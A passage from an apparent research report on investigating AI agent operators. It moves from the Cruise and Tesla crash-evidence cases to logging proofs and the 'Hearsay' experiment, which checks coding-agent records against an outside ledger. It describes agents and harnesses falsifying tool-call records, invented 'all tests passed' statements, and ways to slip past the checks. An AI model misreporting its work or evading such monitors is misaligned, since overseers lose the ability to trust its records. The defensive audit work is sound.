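NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested. On 30 September 2024, it announced a settlement under which Cruise would pay $1.5 million and accept closer supervision for at least two years. In November 2024, Cruise admitted a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if the company kept its commitments for three years.

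The law firm's conclusion on intent is hard to reconcile with that admission. Both call for caution, because the firm worked for the companies it was investigating and Cruise made its admission to settle a case. No court tested either version. The facts about the record are clearer. Cruise kept the recording intact and gave NHTSA a complete copy within a day, but its written reports were false. The prosecutors did not accept that sending the video had corrected the reports.

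### The missing crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that controls speed and steering but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car crossed an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Although McGee was the driver, Tesla held the crash data and became the defendant, so its position was much like that of an operator under investigation.

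The plaintiffs wanted the "collision snapshot", a package of data that includes what the car's cameras detected before the crash. Tesla said it didn't have it. In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui use court records and testimony to trace what happened to the snapshot. Immediately after the crash, the car uploaded it to Tesla, and Tesla's system sent back a confirmation. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably later taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database.

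The Florida Highway Patrol had the car's hardware, and about two months after the crash its investigator took two of the computers, including the Autopilot unit that contained the snapshot, to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

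It mattered whether anyone had switched on the unit because deleting a file usually removes only the computer's reference to it, leaving the contents on the chip until new data overwrite them. A forensic engineer for the plaintiffs testified that starting the unit could trigger automatic processes, including software updates, on the chip that held the snapshot.

In 2024 the plaintiffs got the units back from the police. Tesla suggested powering up the Autopilot unit to see what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known as greentheonly, refused, and the two sides eventually agreed that he could extract the data himself. That October, more than five years after the crash, he examined a forensic copy, a duplicate of the chip's contents that can be studied without altering the original. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion and the confirmation that Tesla had received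 the snapshot.

He determined from the data that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead, then a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee. Tesla argued that the same images proved he would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

### Tesla's explanation and the verdict

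Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the company had thought it didn't have the snapshot, then found that it did. He later called its handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. His account has some support, since Tesla considered the snapshot helpful to its defence and said it had produced similar data in other cases. Switching on a computer to see what it contains is also an obvious suggestion, even if a forensic examiner would object.

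Tesla's storage system may account for part of the confusion. An index links each snapshot to the car's Autopilot unit, while the files go to separate servers under a trip number, according to Tesla's description in an order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025). If someone had removed the index entry but not the files, a search by unit would have missed the data. This is one possible way to reconcile the testimony about deletion with Tesla's later statement that it had the data all along, but it would not explain the technician's withdrawn testimony.

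Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had intentionally withheld the data, but she ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) describes this as a finding that there was "no coverup", which is stronger than what the judge wrote.

On 1 August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% at fault. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), it awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing among other things that the missing data had nothing to do with whether the car was defective and had turned the jury against it. Tesla pointed out that Bloom had ruled the data dispute irrelevant to punitive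 damages, yet had let the plaintiffs present it in closing as a sign that Tesla knew it was at fault. The objection is serious because a company can mishandle records even when its product is sound.

Bloom rejected the motion in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, filed a brief supporting Tesla. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also backed Tesla in a brief led by Florida, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as still pending in August.

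### Custody, copies and transfer records

The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's answer because the police had kept the car's computers. But the police investigator, who had the right device in 2019, relied on Tesla to read it and left with a drive of supposedly corrupted data. The plaintiffs made progress only when someone who did not work for Tesla could examine the device's contents.

It also helped that the snapshot had existed in two places. The copies were not independent at first, because Tesla's software controlled both and marked one for deletion as soon as it had the other. Tesla could no longer reach the car's copy once police had custody of the hardware.

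The confirmation message was valuable because a record of a transfer can prove that a company received data even if every copy is gone. Once the plaintiffs had the message, Tesla could no longer say that the data might never have reached its servers, and had to explain where the data had gone.

This method may not work for much longer. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a car that crashed today. An investigator who holds a locked device still needs the manufacturer's help to read it.

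### Recorders that the law requires

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, deals with that problem for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways and similar roads while the driver remains ready to take over. The European Union and Japan apply the regulation, but the United States does not.

Each car must have a recorder called a data storage system for automated driving. It must log when the driving system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins or ends an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision. It must also log serious failures and any minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which the car stops itself because the driver hasn't responded or something has failed. Each entry needs the date, the time to the second, the reason where one applies, and a way to identify the software version.

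The manufacturer must protect the data against manipulation and make sure an investigator can retrieve them after a severe crash, even without the car's main power. The data must be readable through a standard interface, at least the diagnostic port that garages use. Under the regulation, national and regional law determines who may read them. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest entries first.

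The regulation applied to neither Cruise's taxi nor McGee's Tesla. In San Francisco, a recorder of this kind would have logged a collision followed by another manoeuvre, though not the woman under the car. Those entries would have prompted the question that nobody asked at the NHTSA meeting. In Florida, a recorder could have established whether Autopilot was on, which was hardly in dispute, but not what the cameras detected. A mandatory recorder mainly shows whether the person or the machine was in control. Explaining why the machine acted as it did takes more detailed data, which the regulation does not require manufacturers to store.

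### What carries over to software agents

Unlike a crashed car, a software agent usually leaves nothing for the police to keep. It often runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the operator deletes when the task ends. On rented hardware, the deleted contents are rarely recoverable. Resets had a similar effect on the records of OpenAI's agents. The closest equivalent to keeping the wreck is to copy the agent's disk and memory immediately after an incident and give the copy to someone outside the company. Someone would have to do this within hours, perhaps before anyone has complained. Penalties for destroying evidence may encourage an operator to make the copy, but they can't restore a machine that has already been deleted.

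Transfer records apply much better to investigations of AI agents. When a mail server accepts a message, it sends an acknowledgment, and both servers normally log the exchange. File uploads usually leave similar records. These can disappear too, so an investigator should ask the other companies for them early.

A law could also require agents to have a recorder that logs each start and stop, each software change, and each time a person approved an action or took over. Choosing which events to log is harder for an agent than for a car, because an agent can do harm with an email that is unusual only in its contents. The recorder would have to be kept where the operator could not alter it, because police could not preserve it by impounding a vehicle, as they can after a crash.

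The DMV's mistake is the easiest to avoid. An investigator should ask for the original file rather than watch a presentation, and hash it on receipt. If the two sides later disagree about which version the operator supplied, they can compare the hash with the files on the operator's computers. That comparison would have settled the argument over Wood's video if the DMV had received a file on 3 October.

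## One claim about an agent's emails, tested against five states of the evidence

The consultancy accused of leaking its client's bid might tell the regulator that a person approves every external email its agent sends. If that is true, either somebody approved the email to the rival or the agent did not send it. Zhao tests the same claim, made by an invented firm, against five sets of invented records. Zhao did not run an agent or try the method on planted violations, so the case does not show how often such a check would succeed. It leads to a proof about what any check could establish.

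### Making the claim checkable

The claim is too vague to check as worded, because the firm could count a click in a chat window as approval for one email and a manager's standing permission as approval for another. Zhao calls a claim auditable if the investigator can obtain the relevant records and everyone has settled the following points before anyone reaches a verdict.

| Part | In the rewritten claim |
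|---|---|
| Policy | Version 3 of the firm's policy P-7: before the agent sends an external email, a user must approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash |
| Scope | External emails the agent sent in March |
| Records and writers | The agent's own log, an authorisation server's log of grants and a mail gateway's log of deliveries; other teams run the server and the gateway |
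| Decision rule | Supported if every delivery matches a grant, contradicted if an authenticated delivery has none, and otherwise undecidable |

A grant is a permission that the authorisation server, a system separate from the agent, issues and records. The version number stops the firm from defending a March email by citing a looser policy it adopted in April. EU law requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, but it doesn't name the records that would settle a claim like this one.

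The third verdict comes from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which applies it to single actions. The paper shows that if a log's format lacks a field that a policy depends on, nobody can tell from that log whether the operator followed the policy, however many events it contains. If none of the firm's logs had a field for the attachment's hash, no number of entries would show compliance with P-7.

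### The five states

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's list of tools and its approval settings | Claim undecidable |
| B | All three logs agree on email tx-19, and the server has the user's approval | This email complies, but the claim needs every other delivery matched too |
| C | For tx-23, a confirmation in the agent's chat interface and a delivery in the gateway's log, but no grant in a complete server log | This email violates P-7, so the claim is contradicted |
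| D | For tx-31, no grant in any surviving record, and no server log for that hour | This email is undecidable |
| E | A valid signed log of three emails, and a gateway log of four | The fourth email is undecidable |

In State A, the settings may well require approval, but they contain no record of emails, so they cannot show whether the agent sent any in March or whether it used a route the settings did not cover.

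State B is about the strongest evidence possible for one email, because three systems with different owners recorded the same recipient and attachment hash. The firm would need the same match for every other email in March.

In State C somebody apparently clicked to confirm the email, and the firm might reasonably see this as approval, but the agent's own interface recorded the click. Zhao relies here on a draft standard by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force has since adopted. Under the July text (IETF, 2026), such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and the agent must tie them to a grant from the authorisation server. One method in the draft is for the server to ask the user through a separate channel, such as a phone notification. The verdict means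 that the firm broke its own policy, even if the user did want to send tx-23.

In State D, a storage migration destroyed the server's log for the relevant hour. A grant may have existed, so Zhao considers it an error to report a violation and would report the lost log as a separate failing. This is logically right, but it means an operator that never had a grant does better by losing the server's log than by keeping it. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when records are missing. A regulator could fairly be less lenient with an operator whose log disappeared after the complaint.

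In State E, every check on the agent's log passes, but the gateway shows a fourth email that is not in the log. The agent may have sent it outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for the email, but P-7 covers only what the agent sends. If the gateway had recorded the agent as the program that connected to it, the email would contradict the claim, as tx-23 does. Nian and colleagues grade log integrity on a four-step scale with signed logs at the top, so this log would earn the highest grade even if it were missing an email.

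### Why the agent's log cannot settle the claim

Zhao's proof uses a simple model with several assumptions. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It may leave out an action but never records one it did not take. Independent writers, here the gateway and the authorisation server, accurately record what passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. An approval recorded for a signed-in account came from the account's holder. A complete record contains every event of its kind for its period.

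A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. It can return "undecidable" for any claim and still be sound.

The agent's log would be identical under two possible histories of March. In one, the agent sent two emails, both with grants. In the other, it sent the same two emails and a third without a grant, and the harness left the third out of the log.

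1. A rule that reads only this log must return the same verdict for both histories, because it has the same input.
2. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, where the claim is false.
3. "Contradicted" would be wrong in the first, where the claim is true.
4. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable".

The same argument applies to any log the agent's team could produce. If the claim is false, "supported" is the wrong answer. Even if the claim is true, the same log would fit a history in which the agent sent one more email, without a grant, and the log left it out, which would make the claim false. A sound rule that reads only the audited party's records can therefore never return "supported".

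Hashes, signatures and anchors do not help distinguish the two histories, because the operator would seal the same log in both. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which protects agent logs with hashes on a blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal. When Dai and colleagues made a harness falsify its record in 28 runs, the harness's own hash chain verified every time.

Soundness is stricter than ordinary auditing because a single possible exception blocks support for a claim. The PCAOB asks for evidence that gives an auditor a reasonable basis for an opinion, and auditors often test samples. Suppose the gateway delivered 1,000 emails in March and an auditor found grants for all 100 emails in a random sample. At the usual 95% confidence level, nearly 30 of the 1,000 could still lack a grant, so the sample is good evidence that the firm mostly follows its policy but not that every email had a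 grant. The auditor could draw that sample only because the gateway had kept a separate list. The PCAOB also warns that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, and a second seal on the same log is more evidence of the same type.

### What the person approved

An independent record that someone approved an email is still not enough if it leaves out the recipient and contents. Suppose an employee of the consultancy approves "send the summary to the client", but the agent sends the full bid to the rival. A log with only the time and the word "approved" would look the same whether or not the employee had agreed to that recipient and that file. By the argument above, no sound rule could then support the claim that a person approved each email's details.

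P-7 avoids this by binding the approval to the action's arguments, the details that determine its effect. The grant contains the recipient's address and the attachment's hash. If the agent changes either, the gateway's record no longer matches the grant. The IETF draft includes a similar token, which permits one particular transaction and stops working if someone changes a detail such as the payment amount. But the draft's minimum log fields include the tool and the requested action, and don't expressly require the arguments. Zhao recommends adding them.

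A matching hash shows that the agent sent the file named in the grant, but not that anyone opened the file or understood the request. Asking a person to approve every email may even make this worse, because, as *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) argues, people under load approve every prompt without much thought. Zhao prefers a single approval for a defined batch, which an investigator can still check against each email. A batch of twenty named recipients and one attachment seems manageable, but a grant for "all client correspondence this month" would defeat the purpose.

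A well-formed record of approval can also be false. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), which relies on Zhao's result in studying how institutions record decisions, notes that such a record passes every automatic check on its form.

### Why refuting the claim takes less evidence

The claim covers every email, so a single email sent without a grant refutes it. In State C, the gateway's record and the agent's own entry establish that the agent sent tx-23, and the server's complete log has no grant for it. Under the model's assumptions, the email went out without a grant in every history that fits those records, so "contradicted" is correct whatever else happened in March. To support the claim, the firm would need independent records that would reveal any email sent without a grant, including emails nobody has complained about.

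Even the refutation depends on one record being complete, because the investigator relies on the absence of a grant. (If P-7 banned emails to competitors outright, one authenticated delivery would be enough.) Permission logs can lose entries by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that writes each permission decision to a hash chain before the agent may act. Over 70 runs with crashes and other faults, the system lost no decision that it had returned to a client. Shaw then weakened the system so that the database confirmed entries before saving them to disk. Crashes in five runs erased seven decisions that clients had already received, but every hash chain still passed verification.

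A log can lose even more records when several writers use it at once. In the tests in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a shared log silently lost about 10% of its records with two writers and 31% with eight. An investigator who treated such a log as complete would accuse the firm of sending emails without approval when the log had lost the approvals. Before treating a missing approval as evidence, the investigator should find out how the server saves its entries and whether it crashed that month.

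### Checking the records in both directions

An investigator can run the auditor's tests for occurrence and completeness together by comparing the agent's log with the gateway's log in both directions.

| Gateway log | Agent log | What to examine next |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Matching entry | Whether a grant covers this recipient and attachment |
| Email | No entry | An omission, a send outside the logged path or another user of the account |
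| No email | Entry | An invented entry, a failed send or a route around the gateway |

Checking only that each email in the agent's log also appears in the gateway's records would miss the fourth email in State E, because all three logged emails would match. The comparison with the grants needs more care, because an approval without an email often has an innocent explanation. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests left a recorded decision even though the client never received an answer.

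Metere makes two-way matching a formal requirement for agents. The visible effects of a run must correspond one to one with the actions that the log lists as approved and executed. Metere assumes that nobody has compromised the software running the agent or the log's storage. The rule therefore protects an operator from malicious add-ons to its agent. It also helps an investigator who suspects the operator, but only if the list of effects comes from someone other than the operator.

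### If the assumptions fail

If the regulator suspects the whole company, the audited party includes the teams that run the gateway and the authorisation server. The three logs in State B then come from a single source. Their agreement shows only that the company's systems are consistent with one another, so the logs cannot support the claim under any sound rule.

The refutation in State C holds up better. Strictly speaking, tx-23 becomes undecidable, because the company might have left a grant out of the server's log. In practice, a company would rarely delete an approval that would clear it, and would have more reason to add one after the complaint. An earlier anchor of the grant log would expose such an insertion.

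The regulator would have to seek support outside the company, for instance from a mail provider that runs the gateway under contract. Recipients can confirm that particular emails arrived, but nobody can ask every possible recipient.

The model also rules out invented entries, although OpenAI's agents falsified tool-call records in dozens of transcripts. If the audited party can invent entries, the earlier impossibility results still hold, because the two histories with the same log remain possible. But the refutation gets weaker, because in State C the agent's own entry tied the agent to tx-23. If that entry could be false and the gateway shows only a shared account, the sender is unknown, as in State E. A company might have a motive to invent such an entry if it wanted to blame its agent instead of the employee who leaked the file.

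Approvals are open to the same doubt. An agent that controls the user's browser might click "approve" itself under the user's account, so it is safer to request approval on a separate device.

The remaining weakness is that an action can bypass the gateway. *CONTINUITY* (2026), which proposes a system for checking agents' actions, reports a test in which an action took effect through an alternative path while every receipt on the normal path remained correct. Operators may also overestimate how much their gateways cover. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a checkpoint built into an operating system, withdraws an earlier claim that all 123 paths from agents to the system passed through a control. A new test listed 59 paths, of which 43 passed through a control.

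Numbering can expose some deletions. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes recorders outside the agent's control that number every event on a channel, so that a missing event leaves a gap in the sequence. Numbering can't reveal an email that never passed through a recorder, because that email never received a number.

The firm's settings are weak evidence that no such route existed, for the same reason as in State A. The investigator could have someone try to send mail from the agent's environment without going through the gateway, and ask the cloud host for records of connections to any other mail server in March. Neither step would reveal a file that the agent uploaded to a sharing site, but the claim covers only emails.

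## An experiment on checking agent records against an outside ledger

Zhao proved that nobody can establish from an operator's log alone that the log is complete. An investigator therefore needs a second record from somebody else. In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues built such a record for coding agents. They falsified the agents' own records in several ways, compared them with the second record, and found nearly all the falsifications. However, they assumed that the operator was honest, which an investigator often cannot do.

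### Sixteen frameworks without a checkable log

The researchers first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a log that an outsider could check against something the framework had not written itself. Three kept an audit log that the software only added to, but a reader still had to trust that software. Two of the three also rewrote or deleted parts of their main session records in normal use.

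Claude Sonnet 5 scored the frameworks and had to cite a file and line for each score. A DeepSeek model repeated the scoring and also found no such log. People checked this property in only one framework, where the two models disagreed, so the result depends mostly on AI models reading code. But anyone can read the code of all sixteen frameworks, and a single counterexample would refute the result. The survey left out agents whose source code is secret, such as Claude Code, and four of the sixteen frameworks had hardly changed in a year.

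The researchers compared records they had not altered with their own ledger and found that SWE-agent had lost 37 of the 412 tool calls GPT-5.5 made in 28 runs. The losses affected 19 of those runs. SWE-agent had refused 21 of the lost calls because they arrived together and 14 because of an argument in the call, and the researchers could not explain the other two. They examined 365 unaltered records from five harnesses and found 33 with gaps or mislabelled entries that could mislead a reader. SWE-agent had written 31 of those.

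### The runs, the readers and the alterations

The experiment used five of the sixteen frameworks. Programmers normally supervise three of them (aider, cline and opencode), while SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent run unattended. Each agent had to repair a fault in a small software project. Eight of the fourteen tasks recreated failures from real production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of bugs from open-source projects.

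The researchers ran every task twice in each harness with Claude Sonnet 5, for 140 runs, and twice more with DeepSeek V4 Pro. They later ran three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5, for another 84 runs, and then the remaining two. They stopped any run that reached seven minutes.

Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read the records of the first 140 runs. For each run, a model received the record and two documents that the researchers had produced themselves, the output of the failing test before the run and a list of the final changes to the code. The model had to reconstruct the agent's steps, name the fault and judge whether anyone had altered the record. It also had to quote passages to support its answers, so that the researchers' software could trace each quotation to whoever had written the text. Thirty-three acquaintances of the researchers volunteered to do parts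 of the same work.

For the question about alterations, a script made an altered copy of each of 115 records. It deleted an entry in 46 copies, rewrote an entry in 28 (for example, by changing a test result from failed to passed), and added a fabricated entry in 41 by duplicating a genuine one and changing a detail. The researchers revised the script until Claude, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, could pick the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Readers had a harder task because they saw one copy at a time.

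### Right about the fault, wrong about the evidence

The readers were good at diagnosing faults when they had the harness's record. Claude named the right fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. With only the final code, they were right in 17%, 3% and 14% of runs. The volunteers, deciding by majority, got 11 of 14 runs right. The percentages are based on the majority verdict of three AI graders and depend somewhat on the grader. The strictest grader alone would have given Claude 72% and Gemini 49%.

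An investigator may not even need the harness's record for this purpose. In another condition, the researchers withheld it and gave the readers an outside recording of the processes, file changes and terminal output. Claude still named the fault in 86% of runs. (The harness had written much of the terminal output, so the recording was not wholly independent.)

The readers were much worse at judging how well they had supported their answers. The researchers counted a quotation as corroborated if it came from something other than the agent's own statements, such as the output of a test. In one record, a tool's output confirming that a particular file was unchanged would count as corroboration, but the agent's subsequent announcement that all checks had passed would not.

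| Reader | Quotations the reader called corroborated | Quotations corroborated under the researchers' rule | Quotations from text the harness did not write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 69% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 41% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 48% | 16% |

Gemini thus overstated its support by 55 percentage points. Even the researchers' rule is lenient toward an operator under suspicion, because it accepts tool output that the harness had saved. The last column gives the share that an operator could not have invented through its harness. In this condition, all of that share came from the researchers' two documents. An investigator who receives an AI-written analysis of an operator's log should therefore check who wrote each quoted passage. Such a check could have helped METR's investigators, who had to rely on a model to read OpenAI's transcripts.

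### How often readers noticed an altered record

| Reader | Altered copies flagged, of 115 | Clean copies flagged, of 115 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56 | 6 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 48 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56 | 23 | 33 |
| People, majority of three | 42 | 11 | 31 |

Gemini caught the most altered records, but it also raised more false alarms than Claude. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows why detection rates alone can mislead. A model that judged customer-support runs from only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with certain planted faults. Those faults did not change the reply, so the model was given the same text for the faulty and clean runs and could not have told them apart. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the rate at which a judge flags clean runs from the rate at which it flags faulty ones. By that measure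 Gemini and Claude did equally well, and Gemini's higher detection rate came from being readier to call any record altered.

False alarms matter even more if most records are accurate. If 100 of an investigator's 1,000 records were false, Gemini would flag about 460 records at these rates, and only 85 of those would be false. Claude would flag about 96, roughly half of them false, and would miss 51 of the 100 false records.

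Deletions were especially hard to notice. DeepSeek flagged 22% of the records with a deleted entry, barely more than the 20% of clean records it flagged. People noticed 35% of the deletions and 46% of the fabrications. The researchers had shortened some records by replacing repeated text with placeholders, which accounted for about ten points of Gemini's false-alarm rate, so readers may do slightly better on full records. Newer models may also read more carefully, but no reader can detect a deletion that leaves no trace in the record.

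### Records that were false from the start

The altered copies simulated someone editing a saved file. The researchers also tested a harness that writes a false record in the first place. They modified aider so that in 14 runs it never saved the model's first reply, and in another 14 it added a closing statement that the agent had re-run all the tests and they had passed. The model had written no such statement. The harness's own hash chain verified for all 28 of these false records.

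Claude and DeepSeek then read these records. When asked only what had happened, Claude quoted the invented statement as the agent's own report in all 14 cases, but when asked whether the record was a faithful account, it objected to the statement every time because the record contained no test output to support it.

The ledger did not help the models detect missing replies. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest records.

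### How the ledger works

To get anything done, a coding agent has to exchange messages with its model and run programs or change files. The researchers recorded both the messages and the actions.

1. At the model boundary, all traffic between the harness and the model passes through a proxy, a program that forwards each message and keeps a copy. The harness sends tool results back to the model, so the proxy normally receives those as well.
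2. At the environment boundary, the sandbox in which the agent works logs every process that starts and every file that changes. In a later experiment it also logged each process's exit code, a number that tells the operating system whether the program succeeded.
3. The logging software adds these events to a ledger outside the harness. The ledger is a hash chain, and a public service timestamps its latest hash.
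4. Another program copies the harness's record while the harness is writing it. Any later edit then makes the saved file differ from the copy.
5. After the run, software divides the harness's record into units, each consisting of one statement by the model, one set of tool arguments or one tool output, and compares them with the ledger in both directions.

One direction of the check, which the researchers call the query, looks for units in the ledger that are missing from the record. The reverse check looks for units in the record that are not in the ledger. An invented run illustrates the possible results.

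| Ledger | Harness's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks to run the tests | The same request | None |
| Output: one test failed | Output: all tests passed | Rewrite |
| Model proposes another repair | Nothing | Omission |
| Nothing | Agent reports that it checked everything | Fabrication |

The comparison checks whether text matches, so it does not depend on a reader's judgement. Each record format needs a short rule for dividing the file into units, and exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds, such as error messages. The rest of the system takes about 230 lines of code.

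In the case of the consultancy's missing email, the proxy would have copied the model's 14:07 request to send the bid to the rival, and the query would have shown that the request was not in the log. The ledger would not prove that the email was sent.

### What the comparison found

| Test | False records found | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Aider writing false records as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
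| Edited copies of the Claude runs | 98 of 115 | Not comparable, since the checks could use the clean copy |
| Edited copies of the DeepSeek runs | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 without later exemptions |
| Edited copies of GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The same for the other two harnesses, added later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The researchers developed their rules on the Claude runs, so those results are weak evidence of how the rules would perform on new records. Fifteen of the 17 misses were in SWE-agent's records, for which this test used only the query. The DeepSeek runs were a fairer trial. The checks were run on each record alone, as an investigator would have to do, and found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 fabrications. Three of the missed fabrications duplicated text already in the ledger, and the other two were in parts of the record that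 the rules do not cover.

On the DeepSeek runs, the reverse check falsely flagged 37 of 115 clean records, nearly a third, when it used only the exemptions that the researchers had named in advance. Most of these records ended with a tool output that the harness had saved but never sent back to the model, because the run was over. It therefore never passed through the proxy, and an honest entry looked like a fabrication. The researchers had foreseen this for cline and later extended the exemption to SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent. That reduced the false alarms to one, but they had written some of the exemptions after reading the records that caused the alarms.

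They dealt with this properly by fixing all the rules and exemptions before the first GPT-5.5 run. The reverse check then flagged none of the 84 clean records, though with a sample of this size the true false-alarm rate could still be about 4%. The researchers also showed that the rules weren't too lax to flag anything. They compared 199 clean records from the DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 tests with the ledger of a different task, and the reverse check flagged every one.

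The zero excludes the query, which reported something missing from 15 of the 84 clean records. Those omissions were real, because SWE-agent had dropped the tool calls. When the researchers added cline, the query also flagged 6 of cline's 28 clean records, because cline had shortened long files in its saved copy. An investigator would have to work out which of these differences were innocent. The scoring script that the researchers had committed to could not decode the database of opencode, another added harness, and counted only three of eight omissions. The table includes all eight, which the query found after the researchers corrected the decoding.

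### Ways around the checks

Because final tool outputs are exempt, the reverse check missed a change in one of the GPT-5.5 records, where the script had switched the last test result from failed to passed. The sandbox's exit code could expose a change like this, since a test program normally uses it to signal failure, but the exit code doesn't record the output's text.

The reverse check also does not cover the prompts in a record, so it would miss an invented user instruction. This could matter a great deal if the consultancy claimed that an employee had told the agent to email the rival.

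To look for other gaps, the researchers gave a DeepSeek model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one undetectable fabrication to each of 100 records. The check caught all 65 fabrications that used new text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine passage, because it only tested whether the passage appeared somewhere in the ledger. For example, an agent could truthfully report early in a run that the tests pass, break something later, and then repeat the report at the end, when it is no longer true.

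After the first 50 attempts, the researchers changed the rule so that each passage in the ledger could be used to verify only one passage in the record, except for tool outputs that a harness legitimately stores twice. The revised rule stopped all of the next 50 attempts, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean cline records that the original rule had passed.

A harness can also give the model false results. In 14 runs, the researchers modified mini-SWE-agent to replace the output of a failing test with a passing result before the model or the record received it. The proxy copied the false result into the ledger when the harness sent it to the model, so the text of the ledger and the record agreed. However, the sandbox had separately logged that the test program failed. By comparing exit codes, the researchers detected the replacement in all 11 runs that had a failing result to replace,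 and had no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

The ledger made one reader, Claude, less accurate on two of the 14 runs. In both, the agent left the fault unrepaired. Claude recognised this from the harness's record alone, but after receiving the ledger as well, it reported both faults as fixed. Two runs are far too few to estimate how often this would happen, but they illustrate that the model side of the ledger proves only what the harness reported to the model.

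Giving readers the ledger changed the share of faults they named correctly by only about two percentage points or less on the original 140 runs, but it led them to quote more text that the harness had not written, by 12 percentage points for Claude and 5 for each of the others. The researchers did not test whether the ledger helped readers spot alterations, so the evidence that it helps detect falsehoods comes from the mechanical comparison.

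### When the operator controls the ledger

The harness was the untrusted party in this experiment. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave the two logging programs separate database accounts and blocked every network route except the one through the proxy, and no connection bypassed it. These measures stop a faulty or deceptive harness from corrupting the ledger and would also make it harder for an agent to tamper with its own history.

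They do not stop the operator, which runs the proxy, the sandbox and the database, from altering entries before anyone timestamps them. The operator could also run the agent without the proxy and then produce a ledger from a different run. An outside company could run the proxy instead, but it would then receive every prompt, including the clients' confidential documents.

The model provider already receives those prompts, so its copies are the obvious check. The researchers retrieved OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs within a day. Every copy matched the proxy's log byte for byte, and the checks produced the same findings when run on the provider's copies instead.

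This is the study's best evidence for investigating an operator, but the operator in the experiment wanted the copies to exist. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Delete chat completion* describes how customers can delete stored calls, and limits this to calls they created with storage switched on. Microsoft also tells Azure OpenAI customers to switch storage on if they want to keep calls. An operator that expects trouble could leave storage off or delete incriminating calls. The provider may have other logs, but an investigator would have to request them from the provider directly.

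A missing copy is weak evidence of deletion, because copies also go missing in honest use. When the researchers added cline and opencode, OpenAI returned copies of only 192 of cline's 268 calls and 234 of opencode's 316. Unlike the other three harnesses, these two stream the model's replies, receiving them piece by piece. All the returned copies matched, but more than a quarter of the two harnesses' calls had no outside copy to check against.

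The provider's copies also cover only the calls the investigator knows to ask for. An operator could send some of an agent's requests through a second account or to a model on the operator's own machines. If the operator is also the model provider, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face case, the operator holds the stored copies too.

### Scope, cost and follow-up

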